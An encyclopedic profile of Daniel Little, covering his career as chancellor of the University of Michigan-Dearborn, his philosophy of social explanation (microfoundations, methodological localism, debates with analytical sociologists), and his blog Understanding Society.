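# Daniel Little: philosopher of social science and chancellor of the University of Michigan-Dearborn

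## Career: from Harvard to the chancellorship at Dearborn

Daniel Little (born 1949) is an American philosopher of social science who was chancellor of the University of Michigan-Dearborn, a public campus on the edge of Detroit, from 2000 to 2018. Philosophers of social science study what counts as a good explanation, good evidence and a real cause in fields such as sociology, economics and history.

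### Training

Little first studied physics and mathematics at the University of Illinois in Urbana. In The News-Gazette, a Champaign newspaper, he recalled a conversation in the spring of 1969 with Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Von Foerster kept a megaphone in his office, along with a travel kit holding his passport and a thousand dollars, because of what he had learned from the rise of fascism in Vienna and Berlin. By 1971 Little had switched from physics to philosophy, and he left Illinois with an A.B. in philosophy and a B.S. in mathematics.

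Little went on to Harvard, where he recalls attending both lecture series that John Rawls gave in 1972 and 1973 and being a graduate assistant for one (Little, 2010, *Marx’s influence on Rawls*). Rawls had just published *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which reshaped political philosophy in the English-speaking world. He agreed to be the primary adviser on Little's dissertation, a study of Marx's *Capital*, and Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science and education, co-supervised it.

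Little's 1977 thesis took up Marx's economic and sociological theory, which Rawls had largely passed over. Rawls lectured mostly on the early Marx's writings about alienation and human nature, and his course assigned about 55 of the 774 pages of the first volume of *Capital*. In *My program of research, circa 1976*, Little (2019) writes that the thesis aimed to develop a new way of reading Marx and a philosophy of social science that would pay closer attention to the details and history of actual research. His first book, *The Scientific Marx* (1986), grew out of the thesis. He kept the second aim after moving on from Marx, and still writes on the front page of his blog that philosophers need to work seriously with practicing social researchers.

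### Posts before and after 2000

The table follows the curriculum vitae that Little issued in December 2020. The end dates in 2025 come from the University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2025).

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | University of Wisconsin-Parkside | Assistant professor |
| 1979–96 | Colgate University | Assistant professor, associate professor (from 1985), professor of philosophy (from 1992) |
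| 1985–87 | Wellesley College | Visiting associate professor |
| 1989–95 | Harvard University Center for International Affairs | Visiting scholar, then associate (from 1991) |
| 1993–96 | Colgate University | Associate dean of the faculty |
| 1996–2000 | Bucknell University | Vice president for academic affairs and professor of philosophy |
| 2000–18 | University of Michigan-Dearborn | Chancellor |
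| 2000–25 | University of Michigan-Dearborn | Professor of philosophy |
| 2010–25 | University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | Professor of sociology |
| 2018–25 | Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy, Ann Arbor | Professor of public policy |

Several of these appointments overlap. Little kept his position at Colgate while holding visiting or affiliate appointments at Wellesley and the Harvard center, and his second Wellesley year coincided with a Colgate sabbatical. For his first two years at the Harvard center, he had a fellowship in international peace and security from the Social Science Research Council and the MacArthur Foundation. He used it to work on poverty and justice in developing countries, the subject of his later book *The Paradox of Wealth and Poverty* (2003). An older curriculum vitae by Little lists an adjunct professorship in Ann Arbor from 2007, so the sociology post began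 earlier than the table suggests.

Little had taught for seventeen years before he became an associate dean in 1993, and three years later he was Bucknell's chief academic officer. Elgass's *Bucknell's Daniel Little named Dearborn chancellor* lists among his duties there overseeing the colleges of arts and sciences and of engineering, managing faculty salaries and merit reviews, taking part in all tenure-track hiring, and working on a strategic financial plan. He also oversaw the university press and the art gallery. By then he had written four books of philosophy, including the textbook *Varieties of Social Explanation* (1991).

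### Chancellor at Dearborn

The University of Michigan has three campuses under one elected board, the regents. On May 18, 2000, the regents approved Little as chancellor of the Dearborn campus after the university's president, Lee Bollinger, recommended him. Bollinger cited Little's scholarship, administrative record, and commitment to "collegial deliberation and open administration". Little took over on July 1 from Bernard Klein, a retired political scientist who had filled in for a year.

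The campus was founded in 1959 with money from the Ford Motor Company and stands on part of Henry Ford's former estate. According to Elgass, it had 8,118 students in the fall of 1999, 230 full-time teachers and nearly 60 degree programs. Ninety-five percent of the students came from Michigan, most of them from greater Detroit. The campus was very different from Bucknell, a private liberal arts university, but perhaps closer to Little's own background. He grew up in Peoria, Illinois, where Caterpillar was as central to the city as Ford is to Dearborn, and his first job was in a Caterpillar tractor factory, as he recalled in UM-Dearborn's *Campus celebrates an updated space named for a long-time leader* (2026).

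In UM-Dearborn's *Chancellor Little discusses his time on campus, looks forward to what's next* (2017), an interview with one of his vice chancellors, Little recalled what a professor had told him about senior administrators at a forum in his first year: "They come, they build a few buildings and they leave." Little replied that he had come for the rest of his career. He did put up buildings, but he also stayed for four terms, longer than any other chancellor of the campus.

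### The metropolitan university

Little's main idea was that the campus should be a "metropolitan university", one that directs its teaching, research and service toward its region's problems and works on them with local organizations. In *UM-Dearborn Chancellor reflects on final year of leadership*, a profile in the Detroit-area online magazine Metromode, he said he wanted students and faculty to affect high school graduation, illiteracy and health. His examples of partners were Southwest Solutions, a Detroit community organization, and ACCESS, an Arab American social service agency founded in Dearborn.

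An earlier chancellor, James Renick, who served from 1993 to 1999, had also wanted an "interactive campus" responsive to the needs of southeastern Michigan, according to UM-Dearborn's *Past Chancellors*. Little mostly added programs and partnerships to carry out the idea. He set up an office for community partnerships, which still exists under another name. In 2013 the campus launched a local branch of Public Allies, a program that places young adults in apprenticeships with nonprofit organizations. With New Detroit, a coalition of civic leaders concerned with race relations, he started a series called "Conversation on Race". The series ran for 15 years and included more than 50 events on campus, according to the University of Michigan's *Building to be renamed for UM-Dearborn’s fifth chancellor*.

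In 2015 the campus received the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching's community engagement classification. (The University of Michigan's *Daniel Little re-appointed chancellor of UM-Dearborn* (2015) gives the year as 2014.) Universities choose whether to apply, and applicants must document collaborations and their effects across their colleges. The classification is the closest thing to an outside assessment of the metropolitan aim, although the foundation relies on material submitted by the applicants.

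### September 11 and the footbaths

Dearborn has one of the largest Arab American communities in the United States, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 came at the start of Little's second academic year. Urana Pridemore, then president of the student government, recalled in 2026 that Little contacted her that day and asked her opinion on keeping the campus open while most places were closing. He wanted students, especially Arab American students, to have somewhere safe and familiar to gather. The campus stayed open. In October he gave the keynote address, "Towards a Global Civil Society", to a meeting of Muslim social scientists in Dearborn. When he looked back in 2017 on what had made him proud, he first mentioned the campus's inclusion of its Muslim students after the attacks.

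In 2007 the campus drew national press coverage over a plan to install foot-washing stations in several restrooms, at a cost of $25,000. The university announced the plan after talks with the Muslim Students' Association. More than a tenth of its students were Muslim, and some washed their feet in restroom sinks before prayer. Water collected on the floors and, The New York Times (2007) reported, the sinks were coming away from the walls. The university's spokesman, Terry Gallagher, said in The State News' *Foot baths for Muslims spark religious debate* (2007) that the stations were for safety: people could slip, others had complained about the state of the sinks, and the university could not stop students from washing.

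Americans United for Separation of Church and State called the plan unconstitutional. Its spokesman, Joe Conn, objected that student money would support religion and that every other faith would now be entitled to the same. The head of the group's Michigan chapter said in ABA Journal's *Footbaths Spur Constitutional Objections* that the stations served a religious tradition and that government may not endorse one. The Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, usually an ally in such cases, did not object. It argued that the fixtures had no religious content and were open to anybody, and that banning students from washing in the sinks without offering an alternative might itself violate their right to practice their religion. The Muslim Observer's *The Fight for Foothbaths at UM-D* (2007) included a comparison to Pope John Paul II's visit to nearby Hamtramck, when the ACLU accepted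 city spending on security because its purpose was to keep the pope safe.

Nobody disputed that the floors got wet, but people disagreed about whether safety was enough to justify footbaths that their users needed for worship. Other universities faced the same question, since more than a dozen had footbaths by then. The State News documented the university's part in the decision, but it quoted Gallagher rather than Little, so Little's own part is not on record.

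### Growth, money and what the figures can bear

Only the footbath dispute drew independent reporters. Metromode's profile rests on an interview with Little. *University of Michigan-Dearborn Chancellor to Serve Fourth Term*, an item about his 2015 reappointment in the regional business magazine DBusiness, follows the university's announcement closely, in places word for word. The university is the only source for figures on the campus's growth, and it released many of them on ceremonial occasions. One was the decision to name the Administration Building after Little, which the regents approved on March 19, 2026, on the recommendation of Domenico Grasso (2026) in *University of Michigan-Dearborn Administration Building Naming*. Grasso, by then president of the whole university, had succeeded Little at Dearborn.

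Enrollment is the most reliable of the numbers. It rose from 8,118 in fall 1999 to 9,339 in 2017-18, an increase of about 15 percent, or less than 1 percent a year. *Past Chancellors* describes 9,339 as a record, while the announcement of the building's new name puts the peak of Little's tenure at 9,468, but growth was slow by either figure.

The make-up of the student body changed faster than its size. UM-Dearborn reports that the number of students of color increased by more than 71 percent over his tenure. The number of African American students rose by 27 percent and the number of Latino students by 164 percent, and by late 2017 minority students made up 26 percent of undergraduates. These percentages are hard to interpret without headcounts, since a small group can more than double by adding a modest number of people. The trend also began before Little, with minority enrollment rising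 from 5.7 to 6.9 percent between 1988 and 1992 under Blenda Wilson, the third chancellor.

The most serious gap in the public account of Little's record is the lack of graduation figures. The university takes in many students who are the first in their family to attend college, and its success depends on how many of them finish. *Past Chancellors* credits Grasso with a 9 percent rise in the four-year graduation rate over three years but gives no such figure for Little's eighteen years. In *Daniel Little Building Naming*, Grasso praised Little at the naming ceremony for helping students "to cross the finish line", but he did not give a number either.

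The introduction of doctoral study is the easiest academic change to verify. Dearborn had no doctoral programs when Little arrived. It awarded its first doctorates, in engineering and education, in 2013, and had launched seven doctoral programs by the time he left. The regents singled out these programs in a resolution of thanks in July 2018, which Guarnieri, Fitzgerald and Merchant reported in the university's newspaper. The campus also gained a College of Education, Health and Human Services, and the faculty grew by 13 percent. The growth in research money is less certain. *Past Chancellors* reports a 166 percent increase in awards, while the university's report on the renaming gives a 116 percent increase in research dollars. One figure may contain a wrong digit, or the two may measure different things, and neither source gives a dollar amount.

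In 2017, Little said his biggest challenge was the "dramatic" fall in state support, which made expensive projects difficult and pushed up tuition. The budget for his last year was $149 million, according to The University Record, and a UM-Dearborn notice reported an accompanying increase in financial aid of 7.3 percent overall and 9.4 percent for Michigan residents. Sharing costs with private developers was one way to cope with the shortage of public money. The campus's first student housing in 25 years, with just over 500 beds, opened in 2013 as a public-private project.

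The university also bought the Fairlane Center, about a mile from the main campus, in 2003, and opened an institute for vehicle engineering in 2006. The largest project was a $90 million Engineering Lab Building. In December 2017, Little still had to raise $17 million for it and said his successor would probably have to raise part of that. He attended the groundbreaking on April 20, 2018, and the building opened under Grasso in 2022.

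### Writing about universities

Little kept publishing philosophy throughout his chancellorship, and in 2007 he started the blog *Understanding Society*. A few of his publications relate to his work as chancellor. With Satya Mohanty, a literary theorist at Cornell University, he edited *The Future of Diversity* (2010), a collection in which academic leaders reflect on American higher education. It followed a June 2005 conference at Cornell on diversity and excellence, where Little spoke and organized a panel. In 2009 he gave a paper to the Social Science History Association arguing that good regional public universities widen opportunity, a case that applies to Dearborn.

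Two later pieces deal with running a university. "Guiding and modelling quality improvement in higher education institutions" appeared in *Quality in Higher Education* in 2016. "University leadership for inclusion and engagement" appeared in 2020 in a volume on field philosophy, the practice of doing philosophy with people outside the discipline on problems they face. This fairly describes how Little saw the chancellorship. Civil rights groups in the region also honored his work on inclusion and engagement, with awards from the Detroit Urban League and New Detroit in 2010 and a Justice Award from the Detroit NAACP and the Arab American Civil Rights League in 2017.

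### Return to teaching and retirement

UM-Dearborn's *Chancellor Daniel Little to step down in 2018* (2017) gave June 30, 2018 as his last day, but he stayed until July 31, and Grasso began the next day. Little then took a long leave. He had been waiting for a full-year sabbatical since first earning one in 1996. Before leaving office, he said that he did not want simply to extend his earlier work in the philosophy of social science, and that he would spend much of the year finding a subject new to him.

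On his return, Little taught philosophy at Dearborn, often in its Honors Program. He also held professorships in sociology and, from 2018, in public policy at the Ford School in Ann Arbor, where he belonged to the program on science, technology and public policy. His UM-Dearborn faculty page, *Daniel Little, Ph.D*, lists his teaching areas as the philosophy of social science and the "sociology of technology failure".

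In 2017 Little expected to teach for another three or four years, but he did not retire until June 30, 2025, seven years after stepping down as chancellor. On June 12 the regents had adopted the customary retirement memoir, naming him professor emeritus of philosophy, sociology and public policy, and chancellor emeritus of the Dearborn campus.

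## How Little thinks social events should be explained

Sociologists often explain one large-scale social fact by another, such as a revolution by improved living conditions, or increased hostility between groups by a decline in social isolation. Much of Little's work concerns how much such an explanation has to include about the individuals involved. In the 1980s he thought researchers had to show how individual actions connected the two facts. He later asked only for good reason to believe that such a connection exists, which brought him into a long dispute with sociologists who want explanations to start from individuals.

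### Marx's *Capital* as social science

In *The Scientific Marx*, Little (1986) took seriously Marx's claim that *Capital* was a scientific explanation of the capitalist economy, at a time when most commentators stressed Marx's humanism or his theory of history. Little studied how Marx explained things in practice more than what Marx wrote about method, and found that dialectics played a minimal role.

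Little wanted explanations of social events to have microfoundations, meaning an account of how individuals, acting in their circumstances, produce what is claimed about a group, class or institution. In a passage that Little (2011) quotes in *Marx an analytical sociologist?*, he objects that nobody can explain a capitalist state's policies just by observing that they serve capitalists. A theorist has to find the processes that shape the policies that way. Similarly, a shared interest in a strike does not explain why workers join one, because, as the economist Mancur Olson had argued, people who would all gain from a joint effort may each prefer to leave the work to others.

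Little argued that Marx's main explanations already had this form. Marx asked what a typical capitalist would rationally do under capitalist property relations, then worked out what happens when all capitalists do it. Little called this an analysis of "institutional logic", and one of his examples is the falling rate of profit. Marx defined the rate of profit as s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machines and materials, and v is wages. A capitalist who buys labor-saving machines can undercut competitors, so they all buy them, and c grows relative to v. Marx thought that only labor creates surplus value, so this lowers the rate of profit, although no capitalist wanted that. If s and v both stay at 100, for example, raising c from 100 to 300 cuts the rate from 50 to 25 percent.

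Little thought that the explanation lies in these steps and that general laws don't add much to it. He therefore rejected the "covering law" model as an account of Marx's reasoning. In that model, explaining an event means deriving it from a law and a set of starting conditions.

In *The Scientific Standing of Marx's Capital*, Little (1985) defended Marx against the historian E. P. Thompson's objection that his scientific ambition reduced a whole society to economic categories. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster's criticism, in the London Review of Books' *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, is harder to answer. Elster also wanted microfoundations, but he found two kinds of explanation in Marx, sometimes in the same work, and one of them puts classes or capital before the people who compose them. Little's reading therefore fits the economic arguments of *Capital* better than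 Marx's work as a whole.

Little did not try to establish whether Marx was right about capitalism. In the book's closing pages, which Little (2010) reprinted in *Marx’s relevance as a social scientist*, he pointed out that finance, unions, professional managers and welfare states had changed the relations Marx studied. Researchers would therefore have to repeat Marx's kind of analysis on modern institutions before drawing conclusions about them.

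### Three models of explanation

Little's textbook *Varieties of Social Explanation* (1991) distinguishes three basic models of explanation. Suppose a village refuses to pay a tax. A causal explanation traces the mechanism, the sequence of events or actions by which a cause brings about its effect. Perhaps the harvest failed, households ran out of grain and the collector came anyway. A rational-choice explanation starts from what each household stood to gain or lose by refusing. An interpretive explanation recovers what the refusal meant to the villagers, who may have thought the ruler had broken an obligation to them. The book won a 1992 Outstanding Academic Book award from *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, according to Little's curriculum vitae.

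Other familiar kinds of explanation draw on these three. A functional explanation accounts for a practice by its benefits, for example a festival by the solidarity it creates. It works only if the solidarity somehow keeps the festival going. Structural explanations appeal to the way a society or state is organized, and materialist ones to its technology and property relations. Both need some account of how people respond to those conditions. A statistical explanation starts from a correlation, but the correlated factors may share a common cause, so the researcher still needs a causal hypothesis.

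Little argues for using several methods because he sees social phenomena as "heterogeneous, plastic, and contingent," as he writes on his blog, meaning that they differ from place to place, people can remake them, and they could have turned out otherwise. A method that works well for studying grain markets may therefore work poorly for studying religious revivals.

In *Methodological Individualism and Methodological Localism* (Little, Bulle and Di Iorio 2023), a discussion with Little, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio objected that the three models overlap. Max Weber, whom Little had placed among the interpreters, treated people's reasons as causes of what they did. Little can accept the overlap, because he had written in *Varieties* that causal mechanisms typically rest on meaningful, intentional behavior. The models cover different parts of an explanation, and a good account of the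 tax refusal might need all three.

### Norms and calculation in the village

In *Understanding Peasant China* (1989), Little used disputes among scholars of Asia as case studies in the philosophy of social science. One dispute was about Southeast Asia. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) that villagers living close to hunger develop shared norms of mutual help and a right to subsistence. Samuel Popkin answered in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that villagers mainly weigh costs and benefits for their own households, and that Olson's problem applies to them as much as to anyone. The two views lead to different expectations about collective action.

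| Situation | If shared norms guide villagers | If individual calculation guides them |
|---|---|---|
| A bad harvest | Better-off households help the poor, and landlords lower rents | Help goes mainly to people who can return it |
| A dike that protects every field | Most households contribute, even when nobody checks | Households shirk unless leaders can watch and punish them |
| Revolt | Follows a breach of customary rights, such as a full tax after a crop failure | Follows the arrival of organizers who can protect or reward participants |

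A historian can't tell from cooperation alone whether villagers are following shared norms or self-interest. In a small village where families deal with each other for generations, even a selfish household has reason to help neighbors it may need next year. Better evidence comes from cases where norms and self-interest would lead people to act differently. A historian could check whether people still contribute when shirking is easy to hide or when they are about to move away, and whether equally aggrieved villages revolt at the same rate with and without organizers. Records of who received relief, and on what terms, would also help. A historian who finds both patterns need not choose one theory for all of China, since villages differed in how stable and closely knit they were.

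Another dispute was about the right unit of study. The anthropologist G. William Skinner divided late imperial China into large regions, each with a densely settled core, a poorer periphery and its own network of market towns. Barbara Sands and Ramon Myers tested this regional approach and rejected it. Little and the historian Joseph Esherick defended Skinner in "Testing the Testers" (*Journal of Asian Studies*, 1989). Skinner's regions are hard to test because they are held together by trade rather than similarity. Their cores and peripheries should differ, and their borders often cut across provinces, so provincial averages can hide the pattern Skinner described.

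### From microfoundations to methodological localism

Methodological individualism is the view that social facts must be explained by facts about individuals. In *Varieties*, Little separates three claims that are often given that name. He accepts that social entities consist only of individuals. He denies that social concepts can be defined in purely individual terms, because a description of a bank teller presupposes a bank. He also denies that facts about individuals must ultimately explain every social fact.

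His alternative, methodological localism, starts from individuals whom local social relations and institutions have already shaped. Little (2012), in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, calls the "socially constructed and socially situated individual" the molecule of social life. The researcher asks how people acquired their beliefs, habits and loyalties through families, schools and workplaces, and then what rules, incentives and other people they face when they act. Their actions maintain or change the institutions that will shape the next generation.

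Little gave Bulle and Di Iorio the example of American department stores in the 1950s. Marketing specialists chose clothes, cosmetics and displays to sell more goods, and shoppers absorbed from them an idea of how a woman should look. The influence reached women through particular shops, films and other people, and it shaped preferences that a rational-choice theorist would take as given. Localism also makes Little suspicious of sweeping claims. He says a researcher who wants to learn how Islam works in America should study communities in Dearborn, Chapel Hill, Los Angeles and Denver, and expect them to differ.

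Many individualists accept that institutions matter. Peter Hedström, for example, calls his position "structural individualism". He is a leading figure in analytical sociology, a school that explains social patterns by the actions and interactions of individuals. Little objects that its members tend to treat structures as a fixed background. He thinks people and structures continually change each other.

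### Coleman's diagram

The American sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram, now known as "Coleman's boat", to show how social causes work. In one version, improved social conditions are at the upper left and revolution is at the upper right. Coleman required the explanation to go down from improved conditions to individual frustration, across to individual aggression, and up to revolution, rather than straight across the top.

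Little argued in 2012 that an organization or a system of norms often has stable characteristics that affect behavior. Those characteristics depend on what people do, but a researcher who is confident that people behave in the required ways may cite the organization as a cause without tracing its effect through everybody involved. Little calls this the "relative explanatory autonomy" of the meso level, the middle range between individuals and whole societies.

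Little added the condition that a cause cited in an explanation must have stable effects. Suppose someone blames poor public finances on a form of tax collection that tempts local agents into corruption. They need evidence that this form of tax collection leads to corruption in different settings, not just in one office, but they do not need to reconstruct every bribe.

Little therefore redrew the diagram with an arrow running directly from one meso-level factor to another, and vertical arrows in both directions between each factor and the individuals beneath it. The vertical arrows show what each factor consists of, and the explanation need not follow them.

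His main example is Robert Sampson's research on neighborhoods and crime. Sampson developed ways to measure properties of neighborhoods, which he called "ecometrics", to find out whether those properties have effects that residents' characteristics cannot explain. His research is good evidence that neighborhoods can have effects of their own. It gives less support to the direct arrow, because Sampson was also looking for mechanisms that lead from the neighborhood to the people in it. Little's later example, the work of political scientist Kathleen Thelen, fits the direct arrow better. Thelen explained the persistence of national systems for training skilled workers by features of each country's political institutions, without modeling the choices of workers and employers.

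### The dispute in *Sociologica*

Little made his case against the analytical sociologists in *Analytical Sociology and the Rest of Sociology*, a 2012 essay in the journal *Sociologica*. He argued that much of the best recent sociology does not explain social outcomes by building up from individuals. The journal printed several replies.

Gianluca Manzo, a sociologist at the French research agency CNRS, thought that Little had caricatured analytical sociology. In *Full and Sketched Micro-Foundations* (2012), he argued that analytical sociologists offer a particular style of theorizing, not the only legitimate one, and already accept that social structures influence action. He also countered Little with Little's own statement, in *Microfoundations, Method, and Causation* (1998), that there is "no such thing as pure social causation" from one macro-state to another.

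Manzo objected mainly to Little's weaker requirement. He argued that researchers can't be confident that microfoundations exist unless they work out some possible ones and check them, and that once they have done so, they have a full account and no longer need the sketch. He added that when Little described how organizations exert causal power, Little always ended up describing how they shape individuals' beliefs, incentives and identities.

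Filippo Barbera, a sociologist at the University of Turin, took a middle position. Barbera (2012), in *Meso-Level Mechanisms and Micro-Level Foundations*, distinguishes causes that generate an effect from conditions that are merely relevant to it. One of his examples is Aage Sørensen's model of careers. In simplified notation, a worker's status at time t is

y(t) = (k/b)(e^(bt) − 1) + y(0)e^(bt)

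where y(0) is starting status, k sums up the worker's skills and other resources, and b reflects the opportunities that open up in the organization. When b is negative, status approaches a ceiling of −k/b. Two equally skilled workers can therefore reach different levels because one organization has more vacancies. But vacancies do nothing by themselves, Barbera argues, since somebody has to want the job and compete for it. He cites Hedström's thought experiment of a pause button that freezes every individual: all social processes would stop at once.

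Little answered his critics in *Sociologica* and in a blog post, *Does the microfoundations principle imply reductionism?* (Little, 2012). He agreed that social structures work only through people, but denied that this makes their causal powers less real. The properties of metals depend on quantum physics, yet engineers explain a bridge collapse by metal fatigue and tensile strength. Stopping the motion of the atoms would stop the collapse, but nobody concludes that engineers must start with atoms.

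The analogy answers Barbera's point better than Manzo's question about confidence. Engineers can test a steel beam repeatedly, but people can reorganize an institution after learning how it works. Little replied that a claim about a social power needs support from either an observed regularity or a good theoretical reason, and he conceded that very large entities may not behave regularly enough. He therefore relies on smaller ones, such as particular property systems, where slightly different rules produce very different behavior. The scope of his argument depends on how many such stable cases researchers can find.

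Manzo was right that Little had been inconsistent. Even the 2012 paper on Coleman begins by requiring "some kind of account" of how individuals produce a structure, then later says that explanations don't need one. Little told Bulle and Di Iorio in 2023 that he held the strict requirement in 1986 but came to find it too strong in the 2000s. It did not match how many convincing sociologists and historians worked, and it ruled out by definition the idea that organizations have stable powers.

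Bulle and Di Iorio doubted that anyone holds the doctrine Little rejects. Coleman himself had written that an explanation need not always go down to individuals, provided it is useful for its purpose. Friedrich Hayek, a self-declared individualist, explained changes in production by changes in prices without knowing each buyer's motives. Little answered that if individualism allows all this, it no longer guides research. The dispute is partly about what "individualism" means, but they also disagree in substance about the direction of causes. Little thinks causes run upward, downward and sideways, and he gives upward causes no special status.

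Other critics thought that Little's foundations were too narrow. The Finnish philosopher Kaidesoja (2013), in *Response to Little by Tuukka Kaidesoja*, argued that an organization consists of people together with their files, computers and written rules, without which they could not coordinate or remember decisions. Little's description of individuals and their states of mind leaves out at least the files and computers. Kaidesoja added that some social behavior, such as unconscious imitation, starts below the level of conscious thought.

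### Second thoughts about individuals

Through all these changes, Little kept to ontological individualism, the view that the social world consists of the actions, thoughts and relations of individuals. *New Directions in the Philosophy of Social Science* (2016) combines it with "weak emergence", the idea that a group can have properties its members lack, but that one can in principle explain those properties in terms of the members and their relations.

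In January 2023 he began to doubt the label. Little (2023), in *Is ontological individualism still a viable social ontology*, reasons that individuals do not come before society in time, since everyone is born into one, and that no one can describe or explain a person's outlook without mentioning social facts. Yet social arrangements depend just as much on the people who maintain them. He concludes that neither side has priority and that each shapes the other over time, a view close to those of the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Margaret Archer. His article "Rethinking Ontological Individualism" (2024) develops the criticism. Little still thinks that institutions exist only through people, but he no longer thinks this makes individuals more fundamental.

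In *Rethinking Analytical Sociology*, Little (2025) credits analytical sociology with successes on a limited range of problems and praises its attention to causal mechanisms. He objects that it oversimplifies human motives and is reluctant to treat institutions as causes. He also thinks it relies too much on agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple actors follow rules and the researcher observes the overall result. To run one, the researcher has to leave out much of what is particular about the people and their setting.

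Little's main counterexample is the Montgomery bus boycott, a thirteen-month protest against segregated buses in Alabama. A simulation could represent residents with grievances who influence one another, but Little thinks it would miss the organizations that sustained the boycott and changed along with it. The sociologist Doug McAdam described these organizations in a history of the civil rights movement. However, Little's argument is based on the models built so far, and a modeler could try to include organizations in a future one.

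On the publisher's page for *Rethinking Analytical Sociology* (2025), the political scientist Andrew Bennett calls the book "masterful" and Kaidesoja finds its account of the school accurate. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so the reaction of analytical sociologists is more informative. In *A more pluralistic analytical sociology*, Little (2026) reports that when he spoke in Turin in April 2026, they told him he had overstated their individualism. Manzo had made much the same complaint fourteen years earlier. Little stood by his reading of the school's founding texts, but he welcomed the younger researchers' openness and proposed that they write a new manifesto. It would give agent-based models a modest place among other tools and recognize organizations as causes.

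### Explaining poverty and judging it

*The Paradox of Wealth and Poverty* (2003) extends Little's interest in institutions to economic development. The paradox is that so many people remain poor in a world that has grown so rich. The American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division held an author-meets-critics session on the book in March 2004, according to Little's *Research Papers and Presentations*.

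Growth reaches households through institutions such as land ownership, labor markets and public services. Suppose a new variety of rice doubles the harvest in two districts. Most small farmers gain in the district where they own their fields, but in the other a few landlords own everything and can raise rents or replace tenants with machines, so the poorest may end up worse off. An economist who looks only at total output would see the same success in both districts.

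Explaining poverty also bears on justice. If property rules help determine who stays poor, and governments can change those rules, then poverty is partly a result of choices that people can criticize. Little draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who measures development by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as living a healthy life or getting an education. By that standard, a policy that raises average income but leaves the poor sick and illiterate has largely failed. Causal analysis can show which reforms would reach a country's poorest citizens, but not how much growth the country should give up to help them sooner.

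## The Understanding Society blog and the later work on history and democracy

Little published the first post of *Understanding Society* on November 2, 2007, in his eighth year as chancellor. The post was about the "plasticity" of organizations, which people remake over time. He quoted it in *Fourteen years of Understanding Society* (2021). By then he was also writing about the Holocaust, failures of large technologies and threats to American democracy.

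### A notebook in place of a book

Little explained in *Thirteen years of Understanding Society* (2020) that blogging let him work on ideas without waiting for a sabbatical to write a book. As chancellor he could find a few hours several times a week, which was enough for a post but not for a long manuscript.

In *Nine years of Understanding Society* (2016), Little recalled that he had originally hoped the posts would together form a "web-based dynamic monograph", a scholarly book that would grow online. He planned to write about ideas in whatever order they came and label each post so that readers could follow a topic across several years. He also hoped software would someday map the connections.

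Little calls the blog "open-source philosophy", after software whose code anyone may inspect and change. He mainly means that readers can follow his thinking as it develops. They can comment, but he writes the posts himself, so the blog is less collaborative than most open-source software.

A post is about a thousand words long, develops one idea and takes him an hour or two to write. In *Eleven years of Understanding Society* (2018) he compared blogging to sculpture, in which the artist starts with a vague idea of a shape and develops it by working the stone. He had also blogged for the Huffington Post, which had far more readers, but he never felt a connection with them. He felt no need to simplify his ideas on his own blog.

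### How a post works

In *Are there patterns of economic development?*, a 2008 post on Understanding Society, Little starts with an old theory in economic history that treats Western Europe as the normal case, where farming modernized, population and handicrafts grew, and cities and factories followed. The theory counts countries that developed differently as deviations. Little thinks the historians Bin Wong and Kenneth Pomeranz have largely refuted it in their books on China.

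Little then turns to a more flexible theory, in which countries can follow several paths. The historian Robert Brenner, for example, traced England's transformation and France's stagnation to different property relations in farming. But Pomeranz found that regions within China developed so differently that the country as a whole may be the wrong unit to study. If historians keep dividing countries into regions, they may end up with a separate story for every place. These histories lead Little to the philosophical question of what social scientists can generalize about at all.

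His answer is causal mechanisms. One of his examples is the "high-level equilibrium trap", the historian Mark Elvin's term for what happened when Chinese farmers had pushed traditional techniques as far as they could go and the population had grown until the land could barely feed it. Little thinks that such a mechanism can recur in unrelated places but lead to different histories because it combines with different local conditions. He moves from Pomeranz to this proposal in a few paragraphs and only lists possible mechanisms. Finding out whether they recur would require comparing several regions.

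The next day, Little asked what standing such claims have, since they are neither pure conceptual analysis nor findings of original research, but he left the question open. In 2020 he called this kind of work "integrative and exploratory", and argued that a philosopher who learns the details of several fields can see connections that specialists miss.

### Output

Little had written 481 posts on Understanding Society after three years, 954 after seven and 1,271 after twelve. The yearly counts in the blog's archive add up to 1,571 by late November 2025.

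| Period | Posts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2007 | 58 | 29 |
| 2008–12 | 703 | 12 |
| 2013–17 | 426 | 7 |
| 2018–19 | 92 | 4 |
| 2020–22 | 215 | 6 |
| 2023 | 48 | 4 |
| 2024 | 7 | less than 1 |
| 2025, to late November | 22 | 2 |

About 77 percent of these posts date from his time as chancellor. He posted only 16 times in the last five months of 2018, after he had left office and had time for longer projects. He also posted less in 2024, perhaps because he was working on *Rethinking Analytical Sociology*, which came out the following year. He wrote at least five posts in 2026, including *Development policies and real progress for the world's poor*.

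### Readers but no referees

Economists helped the blog find readers. Mark Thoma often linked to it on his blog, Economist's View, and Little thinks those links also raised it in search results. Paul Krugman linked to Little's post "Why a war on poor people?" in a column, and most of the post's 16,352 views came within a few weeks of publication. *Blog You Should Read* (2014), from Equitable Growth, a Washington research center on inequality and growth, especially recommended the posts on agent-based models.

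The historian who edited Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, wrote in 2011 that "blog" did not quite describe what Little was doing. Readers could by then download the posts as a 1,234-page PDF. In *Continuous Publishing and Being an Open-Source Academic* (2013), the sociologist Mark Carrigan called Understanding Society the best theory blog on the internet.

These recommendations suggest that specialists found the blog useful, though they could recommend it without checking its arguments. Little reported 12.7 million page views between 2010 and late 2021, but this figure is harder to interpret because most visitors came from search engines, looking for a term such as "social structure", and only a few hundred a day were regulars. Instructors also increasingly assigned his posts in their courses, which may be more significant than the traffic.

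The blog suits Little's curiosity because he can write about subjects that no single journal would be likely to cover. After a chance invitation to a publisher's party in Milan in January 2020, he read several chapters of the book and wrote a post on responsible innovation. He later realized that he would have lost the details if he hadn't written the post. He has also written about quantum computing, the intelligence of octopuses and their relatives, and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device.

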